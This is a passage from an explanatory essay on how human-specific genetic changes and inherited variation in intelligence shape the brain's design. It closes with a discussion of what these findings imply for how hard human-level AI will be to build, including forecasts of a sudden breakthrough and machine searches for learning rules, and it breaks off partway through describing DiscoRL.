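Some of these changes are gene duplications, in which a copying error leaves an animal's descendants with an extra copy of a gene. The copy is often incomplete, and the shortened protein it produces may interfere with the original protein. Other changes alter only one or two amino acids in a protein.

A third kind of change affects regulatory DNA. Human accelerated regions are stretches of DNA that hardly changed during most of mammalian evolution and then changed quickly in the human lineage. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* reports about 3,000 of them, with an average length of about 260 bases. Almost all are outside the protein-coding parts of genes, and many are enhancers, which increase a gene's activity in particular cells. At 2 bits per base, all 3,000 regions would take up about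 200 kilobytes, and humans differ from chimpanzees at only some of those bases.

The quickest way to test a human gene is to inject it into the brain of a mouse embryo and use an electric pulse to drive it into cells. This often makes the cells produce unnaturally large amounts of the gene's protein. Breeding a line of mice that inherits the gene takes longer but can produce more realistic amounts. Researchers also use ferrets, whose cortex is folded like a human's, and marmoset monkeys, whose cortex is fairly smooth.

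To study human and chimpanzee brain tissue, researchers use organoids, clumps a few millimetres wide that grow from stem cells and resemble parts of a fetal brain. They can edit chimpanzee cells and watch them develop, but organoids have no senses or behaviour, so they provide little evidence about learning and none about what an animal wants.

### Genes that add progenitor cells

Neurons in the cortex come from dividing cells called progenitors. Apical progenitors line the fluid-filled cavity inside the embryonic brain. They can produce neurons directly or produce basal progenitors, which move outwards and often divide several more times before they make neurons. One type of basal progenitor, the basal radial glia, is plentiful in humans and scarce in mice, so many researchers think it was important for the expansion of the cortex.

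The gene ARHGAP11B arose about five million years ago as a partial copy of ARHGAP11A. At first, the copy had no effect on basal progenitors. Later, a single-base change altered how cells process the gene's RNA, which gave the protein a new ending. According to *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis*, the new protein works in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy. It makes progenitors rely more on the amino acid glutamine for fuel, which helps basal progenitors multiply.

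Fischer, Fernández Ortuño and colleagues (2022), in *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*, put the gene into chimpanzee organoids. Two days later, the proportion of basal progenitors among the treated cells and their descendants had doubled, an increase of about 10 percentage points. Blocking the protein in human organoids reduced the number of dividing basal progenitors to the chimpanzee level. Together, the two results are stronger evidence than the doubling alone, because the researchers produced the doubling with an artificial switch that keeps the gene on all the time.

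Animal experiments suggest that the extra progenitors do lead to a larger cortex. In *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*, Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018) found that ferrets given the gene had more basal radial glia, a longer period of neuron production and more neurons in the upper layers. In *Human-specific ARHGAP11B increases size and folding of primate neocortex*, Heide, Haffner and colleagues (2020) gave marmosets the gene together with the human DNA that normally controls it. At 101 days, about 50 days before they were due, the fetuses had a larger cortex than normal that had begun to fold. For ethical reasons, the team did not let the animals be born, so nobody knows how they would have behaved.

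*Expression of human-specific ARHGAP11B in mice leads to neocortex* (2021) reports that adult mice with the gene had a larger cortex, more flexible memory and less anxiety. The lower anxiety could reflect a change in the mice's drives, but a different cortex could also change how a mouse reacts to an unfamiliar place.

The NOTCH2NL genes delay the production of neurons. They are partial copies of NOTCH2, which belongs to a signalling system that helps keep progenitors from turning into neurons. Their shortened proteins strengthen this signal, so progenitors make more copies of themselves before becoming neurons. If every progenitor in a pool doubled one extra time, the pool would eventually produce twice as many neurons. According to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, removing two of the NOTCH2NL genes from human organoids makes neurons form too early.

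Real, Hebbar and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications*, compared the NOTCH2NL region of the genome in humans and other apes. Other apes also have partial copies of NOTCH2, but only the human ones seem to produce a stable protein, most likely because they lost four bases near the end. Real and colleagues estimate that these working copies emerged 2.2 to 3.7 million years ago, around the time when the braincases of human ancestors began to grow. The date is uncertain because one copy can overwrite part of another and erase the differences used to estimate their age. Egyes and Gokhman (2026), in *Duplicate, diversify, repeat*, point out that the estimate may date the last overwriting rather than the original duplication.

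People also differ in which of these genes they have. NOTCH2NLA was present on all 69 human chromosomes that Real and colleagues sequenced well enough, but NOTCH2NLB was on only 46. On the other 23, a second copy of NOTCH2NLA seems to have replaced it. The two proteins differ by only a few amino acids, so the replacement may make little difference.

Unusually small heads occur in 72% of people missing the chromosome region that contains most of these genes, and unusually large heads occur in 42% of people with an extra copy of it. This fits a role for these genes in brain growth, but the region contains many other genes. *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance* found that one of them, NBPF14, works together with NOTCH2NLB. NOTCH2NLB enlarges the pool of apical progenitors, and NBPF14 makes more of them turn into basal ones, so testing either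 gene alone would miss much of what they do.

### Four bases in an enhancer

HARE5 is an enhancer that controls the gene for a receptor in the WNT signalling system, which encourages progenitors to divide. In 2015, Debra Silver's laboratory at Duke University gave mice either the human or the chimpanzee version. National Geographic reported that progenitors with the human version divided every 9 hours instead of every 12, and that mice with this version had brains 12% larger. Over 36 hours, cells that double every 9 hours would become twice as numerous as cells that double every 12. Since the brains were only 12% larger, the faster division must have been brief, affected few cells or been offset by other changes.

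*Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* criticises this experiment for not controlling where the added DNA was inserted in the mouse genome, which can affect how active it is. In the laboratory's newer study, *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis*, Liu, Mosti and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by replacing the mouse's own HARE5 with the human version. The Debrief reports that brain size increased by 6.5%, about half the earlier figure. Progenitors first made more copies of themselves and later produced more neurons. Activity in different areas of the cortex also became more independent.

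Liu and colleagues traced the extra growth to four bases that differ between humans and chimpanzees. Identifying one position among 3.1 billion bases takes about 32 bits, and specifying which of the other three bases goes there takes 1.6 bits, so all four changes take about 134 bits, or 17 bytes. Evolution could evidently enlarge the cortex with very little new information, because the rest of the genome already specified how to build one.

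Other studies of regulatory DNA also focus on progenitors. Mosti, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that another accelerated region, HAR1984, promotes neuron production (*Species-specific chromatin architecture and neurogenesis mediated by a human enhancer*). *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution* compared organoids from humans, chimpanzees and gorillas, and found that genes affecting cell shape distinguish human basal radial glia from those of the other apes.

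In a 2025 study, mice without the enhancer HAR123 had more trouble adapting when something they had learned stopped being true. But deleting an ancient enhancer shows what the whole enhancer does in a mouse, which may have little to do with the few bases that changed in humans.

### A gene that slows down synapses

SRGAP2C affects synapses more than it affects the number of neurons. It is a partial copy of SRGAP2A, which makes a protein that helps synapses mature and limits how many form. SRGAP2C makes a shortened version of this protein, which attaches to the original and causes the cell to destroy it. Neurons with SRGAP2C therefore have more synapses, which mature more slowly.

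Schmidt, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A human-specific modifier of cortical connectivity and circuit function*, bred mice whose cortical neurons could produce the human protein SRGAP2C. They traced the source of the extra connections with a modified rabies virus that spreads from a neuron to the cells that send it signals, infecting a few neurons in the upper layers of the whisker area and counting the labelled cells. Neurons with SRGAP2C received more connections from other areas of the cortex, including part of the motor cortex and the whisker area on the other side of the brain, but no more from the thalamus and other regions below the cortex. Their apical dendrites had more contact sites, but their basal dendrites did not.

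This is a change in architecture, and it might affect learning, because several theories of credit assignment assume that apical dendrites receive error signals from other areas. The experiments didn't test whether the extra connections carry such signals.

Mice with SRGAP2C improved faster than ordinary mice when they practised telling two rough textures apart with their whiskers over 50 days. Their success rate rose by 0.57 percentage points per session, compared with 0.39 for ordinary mice, or about 29 and 20 points over the whole training. More of the SRGAP2C mice reached 75% correct, but this difference was only just statistically significant. The faster improvement might reflect better perception rather than better learning. When the researchers moved the whiskers of untrained mice, 34% of neurons became more active in SRGAP2C mice and 23% in ordinary ones, so SRGAP2C may have given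 the brain a clearer signal.

Bramati (2026), in *Humanization of SRGAP2C expression in cortical circuits improves learning*, describes a change that looks more like a change in motivation. Mice had to learn to lick for water after feeling something move their whiskers. Those with SRGAP2C licked more readily, so they received more penalties but also had more chances to learn when licking brought water. Bramati calls this an enhanced drive to lick. However, the gene was active only in pyramidal cells of the cortex, so the experiment didn't alter an inherited drive circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem. The mice might have been just as thirsty as the others but worse at holding back. The work is preliminary and was presented as a conference poster.

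SRGAP2C provides the best evidence that a human-specific gene changes the timing of development. *Exploring the singularity of human neurons* says that synapses take about 5 to 10 years to form in humans, but only months in macaques and weeks in mice. Adding SRGAP2C to mice or monkeys slows synapse development. In *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys*, the gene also delayed myelin growth. Baptiste Libé-Philippot switched off SRGAP2C and the related SRGAP2B in human neurons, then transplanted the neurons into mouse brains. After 18 months, their synapses resembled those of children aged 5 to 10, according to NOMIS Foundation's *Scientists discover unexpected link between genes involved in human brain evolution*.

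The two kinds of experiment make it likely that these genes help to set the slow pace of human brain development, but they don't show that the slow pace helps children learn. The extra connections could account for the benefit in mice, and nobody has separated their effect from that of the slower pace.

### One or two amino acids

The protein TKTL1 differs at one amino acid between Neanderthals and almost everyone alive today. In 2022, Anneline Pinson, Wieland Huttner and colleagues reported that the modern version increased the number of basal radial glia in embryonic mice and ferrets, while the Neanderthal version did not. Human organoids with the Neanderthal version had fewer of these cells and produced fewer neurons. The team suggested that the modern version helps the cells make fatty molecules they need to grow.

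Other researchers soon objected that a few living people carry the Neanderthal version without any known effect on their brains. Pinson and colleagues answered that this version is extremely rare. Its rarity doesn't show how it affects an adult brain, and someone would have to study the carriers to find out. Until then, the experiments are fairly good evidence that the change affects progenitors, but weak evidence that it made modern humans cleverer than Neanderthals.

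NOVA1 helps neurons edit their RNA before they translate it into protein. It also differs by a single amino acid between Neanderthals and nearly all living people. In 2025, Yoko Tajima, Robert Darnell and colleagues gave mice the modern human version. Pups separated from their mothers made different calls, and so did adult males courting females. The change mainly affected RNA from genes connected with vocalisation. An earlier experiment found that the Neanderthal version had large effects on the development of human organoids, but critics argued that the gene editing might have damaged one copy of NOVA1.

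Children have to learn to talk, but mice hardly learn their calls, so the change in the calls is weak evidence about speech. The calls might have changed because of differences in breathing, muscle control or arousal. Any of these could involve inherited circuits in the brainstem, which would make NOVA1 relevant to the view that the genome mostly specifies such circuits. No experiment has yet shown which circuit is responsible.

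FOXP2 has a clearer link to speech, because people with one damaged copy have trouble coordinating the mouth and face movements needed to speak. The normal human protein differs from the chimpanzee version at two amino acids. Neanderthals had the same two changes, so these changes can't explain how modern humans differ from them.

In 2009, Wolfgang Enard and colleagues reported on mice with both changes. The pups' calls differed slightly, although a later study found no difference in the calls of adult mice. The mice also explored less and had less dopamine in their brains. Neurons in the striatum had longer dendrites and showed stronger long-term depression, a lasting weakening of synapses after certain patterns of activity. In 2014, Christiane Schreiweis and colleagues found that such mice were quicker to turn a route through a maze into a habit.

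Of all the well-studied cases, this seems to come closest to a change in a learning rule. Long-term depression is one way synapses learn, and the evidence for dopamine's role in learning is strongest in the striatum. But ordinary mice have long-term depression too. The human version of FOXP2 seems to adjust the strength of an existing mechanism, like raising the learning rate of an artificial network, rather than introduce a new way of determining which synapses should change.

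### Did human drives change?

No well-studied human-specific genetic change alters a drive circuit. The most suggestive evidence concerns dopamine. In 2017, André Sousa, Nenad Sestan and colleagues compared gene activity across the brains of humans, chimpanzees and macaques. *Morphological and anatomical variations in subcortical anatomy between humans and chimpanzees* summarises their finding that the striatum had more human-specific differences in gene activity than any other region they examined, some of them involving enzymes that make dopamine. Humans also had more striatal interneurons containing one of these enzymes than African apes did.

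A newer study, *Comparative analysis of the cellular landscape in mammalian striatum*, found no differences among primates in how common the striatum's cell types are, but found human-specific changes in gene activity. These changes were stronger in the spiny neurons, which make up most of the striatum and respond to dopamine, than in supporting cells. Both studies found that gene activity in striatal neurons is different in humans, but they differ on whether the mix of cells changed.

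According to *Molecular and cellular evolution of the amygdala across species*, neurons with one type of dopamine receptor are much more common in the human amygdala than in the macaque or mouse amygdala. Since the comparison doesn't include other apes, the increase may have happened before the human lineage split from theirs.

These findings describe the results of development and don't identify the DNA responsible. A difference in an adult's gene activity could come from a change in regulatory DNA, different signals from a larger cortex, or experience. *Human resilience depends on distinctively human brain circuitry and development* reports that the basic connections between the amygdala and the parts of the dopamine system involved in reward are much the same in rodents and humans, but the inputs they receive from the front of the cortex have expanded greatly. Human wants could therefore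 be different mainly because an old reward system receives more input from a larger cortex, with few changes to the rewards themselves.

There is almost no evidence on how these changes affect the hypothalamus. *A Systematic Review of the Human Accelerated Regions in Schizophrenia* mentions that an RNA gene containing one accelerated region, HAR1, is active in the adult hypothalamus, but also in the cortex, hippocampus and thalamus, and the gene's function is unknown.

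### Why most of the known cases concern the cortex

| Change | Best-supported effect | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| ARHGAP11B | More basal progenitors and a larger cortex | Architecture (size) |
| NOTCH2NL | Progenitors copy themselves more before making neurons | Architecture (size), through timing |
| HARE5 | Larger cortex in mice | Architecture (size) |
| TKTL1 | More basal radial glia | Architecture (size) |
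| SRGAP2C | More connections within the cortex and slower synapses | Architecture (wiring) and timing |
| FOXP2 | Stronger long-term depression in the striatum | Learning rule (settings) |
| NOVA1 | Different calls in mice | Unclear |

Four of the seven genetic changes in the table mainly affect the number of neurons, and none has been shown to affect a drive circuit. This fits Chen and Macosko's view that the human cortex expanded by repeating one template, while drives change much more slowly. But few researchers have looked for changes in human drives, so the table would probably look much the same even if drives had changed a great deal.

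Many of the searches began in the cortex. *Evolution and cell-type specificity of human-specific genes preferentially expressed in progenitors* looked for human-specific genes among those especially active in the progenitors of the fetal cortex, so it could not have found genes that matter only in the hypothalamus. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* explains that HARE5 came from a search that combined a list of accelerated regions with data on enhancers in developing neural cells. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes* tested eight fast-changing stretches of human DNA for enhancer activity in the brain by injecting them into the cortex of mouse embryos.

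Suppose 100 human-specific genetic changes affect the growth of the cortex and 100 affect drives, but researchers have found 10% of the first group and 1% of the second. They would know of ten changes that affect the cortex and one that affects drives, even though the two groups are the same size.

Effects on growth are also easier to measure than effects on what an animal finds rewarding. A researcher can count progenitors in an organoid after two days. Detecting a change in reward requires raising an animal to adulthood and guessing which behaviour to test. Such a change may not be visible in a mouse. If a change in DNA made human babies enjoy looking at the same thing as their parents, a mouse with that change might behave normally because it lacks the other abilities that make shared attention useful. Even effects on synapses are mostly unexplored. *The effect of human-specific genetic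 variants on neuronal spinogenesis* lists six genes that are linked to dendritic spines, the contact sites on dendrites, and have human-specific variants with unknown effects.

Experiments on one gene at a time also can't show how the changes combine. If ten enhancers each enlarged the brain by 6.5% and their effects multiplied, the brain would be about 1.9 times as large (1.065¹⁰). If all ten sped up the same step in cell division, the total increase might be little more than 6.5%. And if one change enlarged the cortex while another gave its neurons more long-range connections, the two together might improve learning in a way that neither would alone.

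## What do inherited differences in intelligence reveal about the brain's design?

Nearly everyone carries human-specific genes such as ARHGAP11B and SRGAP2C, so these genes can't explain why one person scores higher than another on an intelligence test. But millions of other places in the genome do vary between people. Studies of hundreds of thousands of people have linked many of these variants to test scores, and the results suggest that thousands of them matter, nearly all very slightly. The studies offer clues about which parts of the brain's inherited design vary, but the large number of variants doesn't imply that the design is very complicated. The studies compare individuals within a population, nearly always people of European ancestry, and aren't evidence about differences between populations.

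### Measuring heritability and finding variants

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that comes from genetic differences:

h² = genetic variance / total variance

Heritability doesn't measure how much of one person's intelligence comes from genes. Growing two legs depends on genes, but most people with fewer than two lost one through injury or illness, so the heritability of the number of legs is close to zero.

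The classic way to estimate heritability is to compare twins. Identical twins share all their variants and fraternal twins share about half, so a simple estimate is twice the difference between the correlation in identical twins' scores and the correlation in fraternal twins' scores. If those correlations were 0.8 and 0.5, heritability would be 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6. Twin and sibling studies put the heritability of general intelligence at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026, *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*). The twin method assumes that identical twins' environments aren't more alike than fraternal twins' in ways that affect their scores.

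Twin studies don't identify the specific DNA involved. Researchers first looked for it by guessing which genes mattered. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that this produced no replicable results except for a variant of the gene APOE, which is associated with slightly lower cognitive ability in older people. A genome-wide association study instead tests millions of variants one at a time, checking whether people with more copies of one version have higher scores on average. With so many tests, some will give strong results by chance, so researchers usually accept a variant only if chance would produce a result that strong less than once in 20 million tests.

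Researchers can then add up the estimated effects to give each person a polygenic score:

S = Σᵢ bᵢ xᵢ

where xᵢ is the person's number of copies of variant i (0, 1 or 2) and bᵢ is the estimated effect of one copy.

Savage, Jansen and colleagues (2018), in *Genome-wide association meta-analysis in 269,867 individuals identifies new genetic and functional links*, combined data from 14 groups of people who had taken different intelligence tests. Okbay, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families*, studied years of schooling, which can be recorded for millions of people but depends on much besides intelligence. Van den Berg and colleagues used a short reasoning test from UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million British adults. Many participants had never taken the test, so they estimated the missing scores from 82 other variables.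 Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, analysed about 40 million variants from the whole genomes of UK Biobank participants, including some found on only 1 in 10,000 chromosomes.

| Study | People | Trait | Associations found | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savage and colleagues | 269,867 | Intelligence | 205 regions of the genome | Up to 5.2%, by a polygenic score |
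| Okbay and colleagues | 3.04 million | Years of schooling | 3,952 variants | 12% to 16%, by a polygenic score |
| van den Berg and colleagues | 490,700 | Intelligence, partly estimated | 620 variants | 16%, by all common variants together |
| Wainschtein and colleagues | 347,630 | Reasoning test | – | 33%, by common and rare variants together |

Polygenic scores explain less variation than the variants could in principle, because each variant's small effect is estimated imprecisely. When Okbay and colleagues calculated scores for one American sample, 7% of people with scores in the lowest tenth had a college degree, compared with 71% in the highest tenth. But people with similar scores differed so much in schooling that the researchers say the score can't meaningfully predict an individual's education.

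The whole-genome estimate of 33% is about half the usual twin estimate. *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* reports that both sides of the heritability debate think this study settled it but disagree about what it showed. The test probably explains part of the gap, because it has only 13 or 14 questions and people's scores on two occasions correlate at about 0.6. If the remaining 40% of the variation is noise, the heritability of the stable part is 0.33 / 0.6, or 0.55. This correction may be too large, since real changes in ability between the two occasions would also lower the correlation.

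### A trait built from 10,000 small effects

Suppose that 10,000 places in the genome affect IQ, which has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. At each place, half the copies in the population are a version that raises IQ by *a* points. Each person has two copies of each place, so inheriting a genome is like tossing 20,000 coins. The number of IQ-raising copies averages 10,000, with a variance of 20,000 × ½ × ½ = 5,000 and a standard deviation of about 71.

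If heritability is 0.5, the genetic variance is half of 15², or 112.5. Therefore

5,000 a² = 112.5, so a = 0.15

Each copy of a variant that raises IQ adds 0.15 points, a hundredth of a standard deviation, and each of the 10,000 places in the genome explains 0.005% of the variation in IQ. Someone whose genes put them 21 points above average, a larger genetic advantage than about 98% of people have, would have roughly 10,141 IQ-raising copies instead of the average 10,000.

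The result is a bell curve because many more combinations produce a middling total than an extreme one. With two places in the genome, and so four copies, there is one way to have no copies that raise the trait, four ways to have one, six to have two, four to have three and one to have four. With 20,000 copies, these steps blend into a smooth curve. Many small environmental effects would also produce a bell curve, so the shape isn't evidence that a trait is genetic.

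The example assumes that a second copy of a variant adds as much as the first. Okbay and colleagues tested this for schooling in 2.6 million people and found no variant for which it was clearly false. But the effects can't keep adding up indefinitely, because someone with all 20,000 IQ-raising copies would then have an IQ of 1,600. Simple addition describes small departures from a typical brain, much as a straight line approximates a short piece of a curve.

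The example also shows why early studies found so little. In a sample the size of Savage and colleagues', a variant that explains 0.005% of the variation would typically produce a result 3.7 standard errors from zero, below the usual threshold of about 5.5. Only about 4% of the variants, or roughly 380 of the 10,000, would pass the threshold by luck. The number of variants found therefore depends mostly on sample size.

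### Brothers and sisters

A genetic variant can be associated with schooling without affecting the person who carries it. Parents who carry it may provide a different home environment, or it may be more common in a region with better schools. Wainschtein and colleagues found that fine-scale geography inflated their estimates for both schooling and the reasoning test until they corrected for it.

Comparing siblings removes most of this, because chance determines which of a parent's two copies each child gets. In the example above, that chance alone would give siblings a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points around their parents' average. When Okbay and colleagues used siblings and parents to separate the effects of a person's own variants from those of the family's, the schooling score's association with schooling fell to 56% of its original size. Variance explained depends on the square of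 an association, so a person's own variants accounted for about 31% of the score's predictive power. For a score based on cognitive tests, the association fell to 82% and the predictive power to 68%. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* reports a larger drop of 48% for IQ. The studies used different samples and scores, and it is unclear which figure is more typical.

Even an effect that survives this comparison might not start in the brain. *Lottery, luck, or legacy* recounts a thought experiment by the sociologist Christopher Jencks, in which a society keeps red-haired children out of school. Variants for red hair would then reduce schooling, even when siblings are compared. Real effects on intelligence test scores probably don't arise mainly this way, since the variants involved tend to be near genes that are active in the brain. But *Luck, lottery, or legacy?*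 points out that this tendency doesn't show that every variant acts there.

### Which cells and which ages?

The genes that Savage and colleagues linked to intelligence were especially likely to be involved in the development of the nervous system or the structure of synapses. They also tended to be active in the spiny neurons of the striatum, pyramidal neurons in the hippocampus, and neuroblasts (immature cells that become neurons).

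Yao, Harder and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting genomic results for psychiatric disorders to human brain cell types*, did a similar analysis with the human brain atlas. They found that eight of its 31 broad groups of cells had characteristic genes linked to both intelligence and schooling. All eight consist of neurons, mostly from the cortex, hippocampus and amygdala. They don't include the very mixed group that contains most hypothalamic neurons. This seems to favour the learning subsystem over the steering subsystem, but only weakly. Averaging across such a mixed group could hide genes that matter in only a few of its neurons, and intelligence tests aren't designed to measure thirst or sociability. The eight groups were also linked to schizophrenia, depression, bipolar disorder and neuroticism, so they aren't specific to intelligence.

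*Genes associated with cognitive ability and HAR show overlapping expression patterns* reports that genes linked to cognitive ability are especially active in pyramidal neurons in the third layer of the cortex. Everyone has these neurons, but those in which the genes were more active had longer dendrites and faster electrical signals.

Some of the variants probably act before birth. *Comparison of chromatin accessibility landscapes during early development of prefrontal cortex* examined open DNA, which proteins can reach to turn genes up or down. Variants linked to cognitive performance were concentrated in DNA that is open in the developing human prefrontal cortex, though less so as development went on. They were also concentrated in DNA that is open in both humans and macaques, so many of them seem to affect long-standing gene regulation that we share with other primates.

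Other variants may affect processes that continue for decades, such as myelination, but the evidence for this is mixed. *A combined analysis of genetically correlated traits identifies 187 loci* found evidence for genes involved in myelination and in the production of neurons, while Yao, Harder and their team found no link with the cells that make myelin.

### Many variants, simple or complicated design

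Many genetic variants can affect a simple design. Suppose a brain had 20 adjustable settings, such as the learning rate at a certain kind of synapse or the number of times a progenitor divides. If each setting depended on the amounts of 50 proteins, and ten variants affected the amount of each protein, 10,000 variants would matter. But the values of the 20 settings would take only 160 bits to specify, at 8 bits each. The genome would also have to specify the machinery that the settings control, and the number of variants doesn't measure how much information that takes.

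Height is a similar case. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* cites a study of 5.4 million people that found 12,111 common variants associated with height, which together explain about 40% of the variation. Height is a single number, and almost anything that affects growth can change it.

The variants that differ between people also contain little information. In the 10,000-variant example, recording whether a person has zero, one or two raising copies at each place takes 1.5 bits per place on average, or less than 2 kilobytes in total. This is enough to specify one person's version of the brain, given everything people have in common. By comparison, the plausible estimates for the brain's whole share of the genome were in megabytes.

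Many genetic variants affect intelligence, but this doesn't imply that the brain has a simple design. A brain made of thousands of specialised circuits would also have thousands of places where small changes matter.

Association studies also can't detect anything that doesn't vary. If every human has the same working copy of a gene, there is nobody to compare, however important the gene is. Natural selection keeps the most important parts close to this state by removing harmful versions. A broken version of a gene settles at a frequency of roughly

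q = μ / s

where μ is the rate at which new broken copies arise and s is the fraction by which carrying one reduces a person's number of children. With μ = 1 in 100,000 and s = 0.2, one copy in 20,000 is broken, so about one person in 10,000 carries one. Suppose it lowers IQ by half a standard deviation, or 7.5 points. That is 50 times the effect of one copy in the earlier example, yet the gene would explain only 0.0025% of the variation, half as much as one of those 10,000 places. A list of variants ranked by how much variation they explain is therefore a poor guide to which parts the brain needs most.

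### What broken genes add

Researchers study parts that selection protects by looking for the few people in whom one is damaged. In *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023) searched the protein-coding DNA of 454,787 UK Biobank participants for rare variants that cut a protein short. They found eight genes in which these variants were associated with less schooling, slower reactions or lower reasoning scores, typically by between a third of a standard deviation and just over one. Van den Berg and colleagues raised the number to 26 genes, using a looser threshold and their partly estimated scores. Damage to any of the 26 was associated with lower scores, and 14 were already known to cause developmental disorders, four times as many as expected by chance.

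Such variants greatly affect the people who have them but explain little of the variation in the population. Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026), in *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, cite an estimate that all rare variants in protein-coding DNA together explain 1% of this variation. They also show that the more strongly selection has acted against losing a gene, the more its loss tends to lower reasoning scores. We would expect this if the parts that vary least include many that the brain needs most.

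The damaged genes do many different jobs. CACNA1A makes part of a channel that lets calcium into neurons, which triggers the release of chemicals at synapses. GABRA2 makes part of a receptor for the inhibitory chemical GABA. ROBO2 helps guide growing nerve fibres, and KDM5B helps control which other genes are active. These genes affect signalling, wiring and development, so they don't single out one candidate. Damage also doesn't show where most of the inherited information is, because an essential part can take very few bits to specify. Even studies of intellectual disability will miss a gene if losing it kills the embryo.

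Savage and colleagues found barely more overlap than chance would predict between the genes they linked to intelligence and those behind intellectual disability or developmental delay. They concluded that intelligence and these conditions mostly involve different biology. But Chen and colleagues later found that common and rare variants partly affect the same regions of the genome, and Malawsky and colleagues found that damage to genes that common variants had already linked to schooling lowered IQ more than usual. Savage and colleagues may have found little overlap because it is often hard to tell which gene a common variant affects, especially when the variant lies outside protein-coding DNA.

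### Tuning

The gene KDM5B shows how severe disability and ordinary variation can be connected. Two broken copies can cause intellectual disability, while people with one broken copy score about half a standard deviation lower on the reasoning test, and many have no diagnosis. Chen and colleagues found that the gene's dose also matters in mice. A common variant that changed the amount of protein made by such a gene by 1% or 2% could have a tiny effect of the same kind. Consistent with this, Savage and colleagues found that variants linked to intelligence were concentrated in DNA that has stayed similar across species. Small changes can evidently persist even in DNA where selection removes more damaging ones.

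Inherited differences in intelligence seem to be mostly different settings of processes that everyone has. Some settings would belong to the architecture, such as the number of neurons or the length of their dendrites, and others to the learning rule, such as how easily a synapse strengthens. Developmental timing could also matter. Malawsky and colleagues followed thousands of British children and found that rare damaging variants were less closely associated with IQ at 16 than at 4. Perhaps some of these variants slow development and the children partly catch up.

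Polygenic scores showed the opposite pattern, predicting IQ better as the children grew up, even after the researchers controlled for the parents' scores. One possible reason is that older children have more choice over what they do. If some variants make puzzles or books slightly more rewarding, children with those variants will practise more, and the gap in skill between them and other children will grow. That would be an inherited difference in drives, but an IQ test can't distinguish it from a faster learning rule or a larger cortex. Association studies might distinguish them by using narrower measures, such as how much people improve at an unfamiliar task after the same amount of practice.

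## What would each answer mean for the difficulty of human-level AI?

Human-level AI could be hard to build even if the brain's whole inherited design fits in a few megabytes, because a short design can take a very long time to find. A learning rule with 20 settings of 8 bits each takes only 160 bits, but those bits can be set in 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, ways. The search becomes practical only if a rule that is nearly right works a little, because researchers can then improve it step by step. The difficulty therefore depends on both the size of the design and whether tests can detect a partly correct version.

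### A single discovery

Byrnes expects a sudden breakthrough. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models (LLMs, networks trained mainly to predict human text) lack. As evidence, he points to the cortex, which he sees as more or less one learning algorithm. That algorithm has to fit in a small genome, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet humans went on to use it to invent farming, science and rockets.

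He guesses that someone will find such an algorithm in 5 to 25 years. He thinks that once it does anything impressive, getting it to superintelligence would take another 0 to 30 person-years of work, spread over two years at most. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better than people in almost every field. He thinks a small group could do this, since training would need about the computing power of one gaming graphics card.

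Byrnes expects little warning because the brain-like algorithm he has in mind wouldn't imitate people. An LLM becomes useful quickly by copying what people already know. A brain-like algorithm would start from nothing, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It would look unimpressive for a long time, and with more training, whatever brought it to human level would take it further.

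He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what LLMs used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten H100 chips, which is closer to what he expects researchers to use, can do roughly 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need a little over three weeks. The claim that this much compute would be enough for human-level ability is extraordinary, but a thousandfold reduction alone is not. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes lists three estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every six to eight months. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction, or about ten halvings, would take five to seven years.

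A long reply to Byrnes accepts that the core may be simple but disputes that progress would be sudden. It suggests that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, which still took years of research to develop. The first brain-like algorithms would probably be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts. Companies would run them in large data centres, possibly combined with LLMs, well before anyone could run them on a gaming card. The reply also estimates that AlphaZero's method needed 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled human play at Go to strongly superhuman play.

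Research on cortical learning rules gives the reply some support. Feedback alignment does well on simple tasks but poorly in deeper networks, so a partly correct rule does work a little. The research also suggests that the discovery might change less than Byrnes expects, because if the cortex approximates backpropagation, AI researchers already have the better version. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) similarly argues that the brain's rule evolved to suit slow, noisy cells, and that the biologically plausible alternatives don't match backpropagation on large AI systems. Byrnes's missing core would then have to be something other than the rule for changing synapses, such as a better way of building a model of the world and planning with it.

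### Machines that search for learning rules

Researchers can now automate part of the search. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, let a program work out both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions. The program trained only on toy problems, but its rule also worked to some extent on Atari games. A larger version, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *DiscoRL*, works as follows:

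1. Many agents play games. Each outputs its choice of action and some extra predictions that have no fixed meaning.
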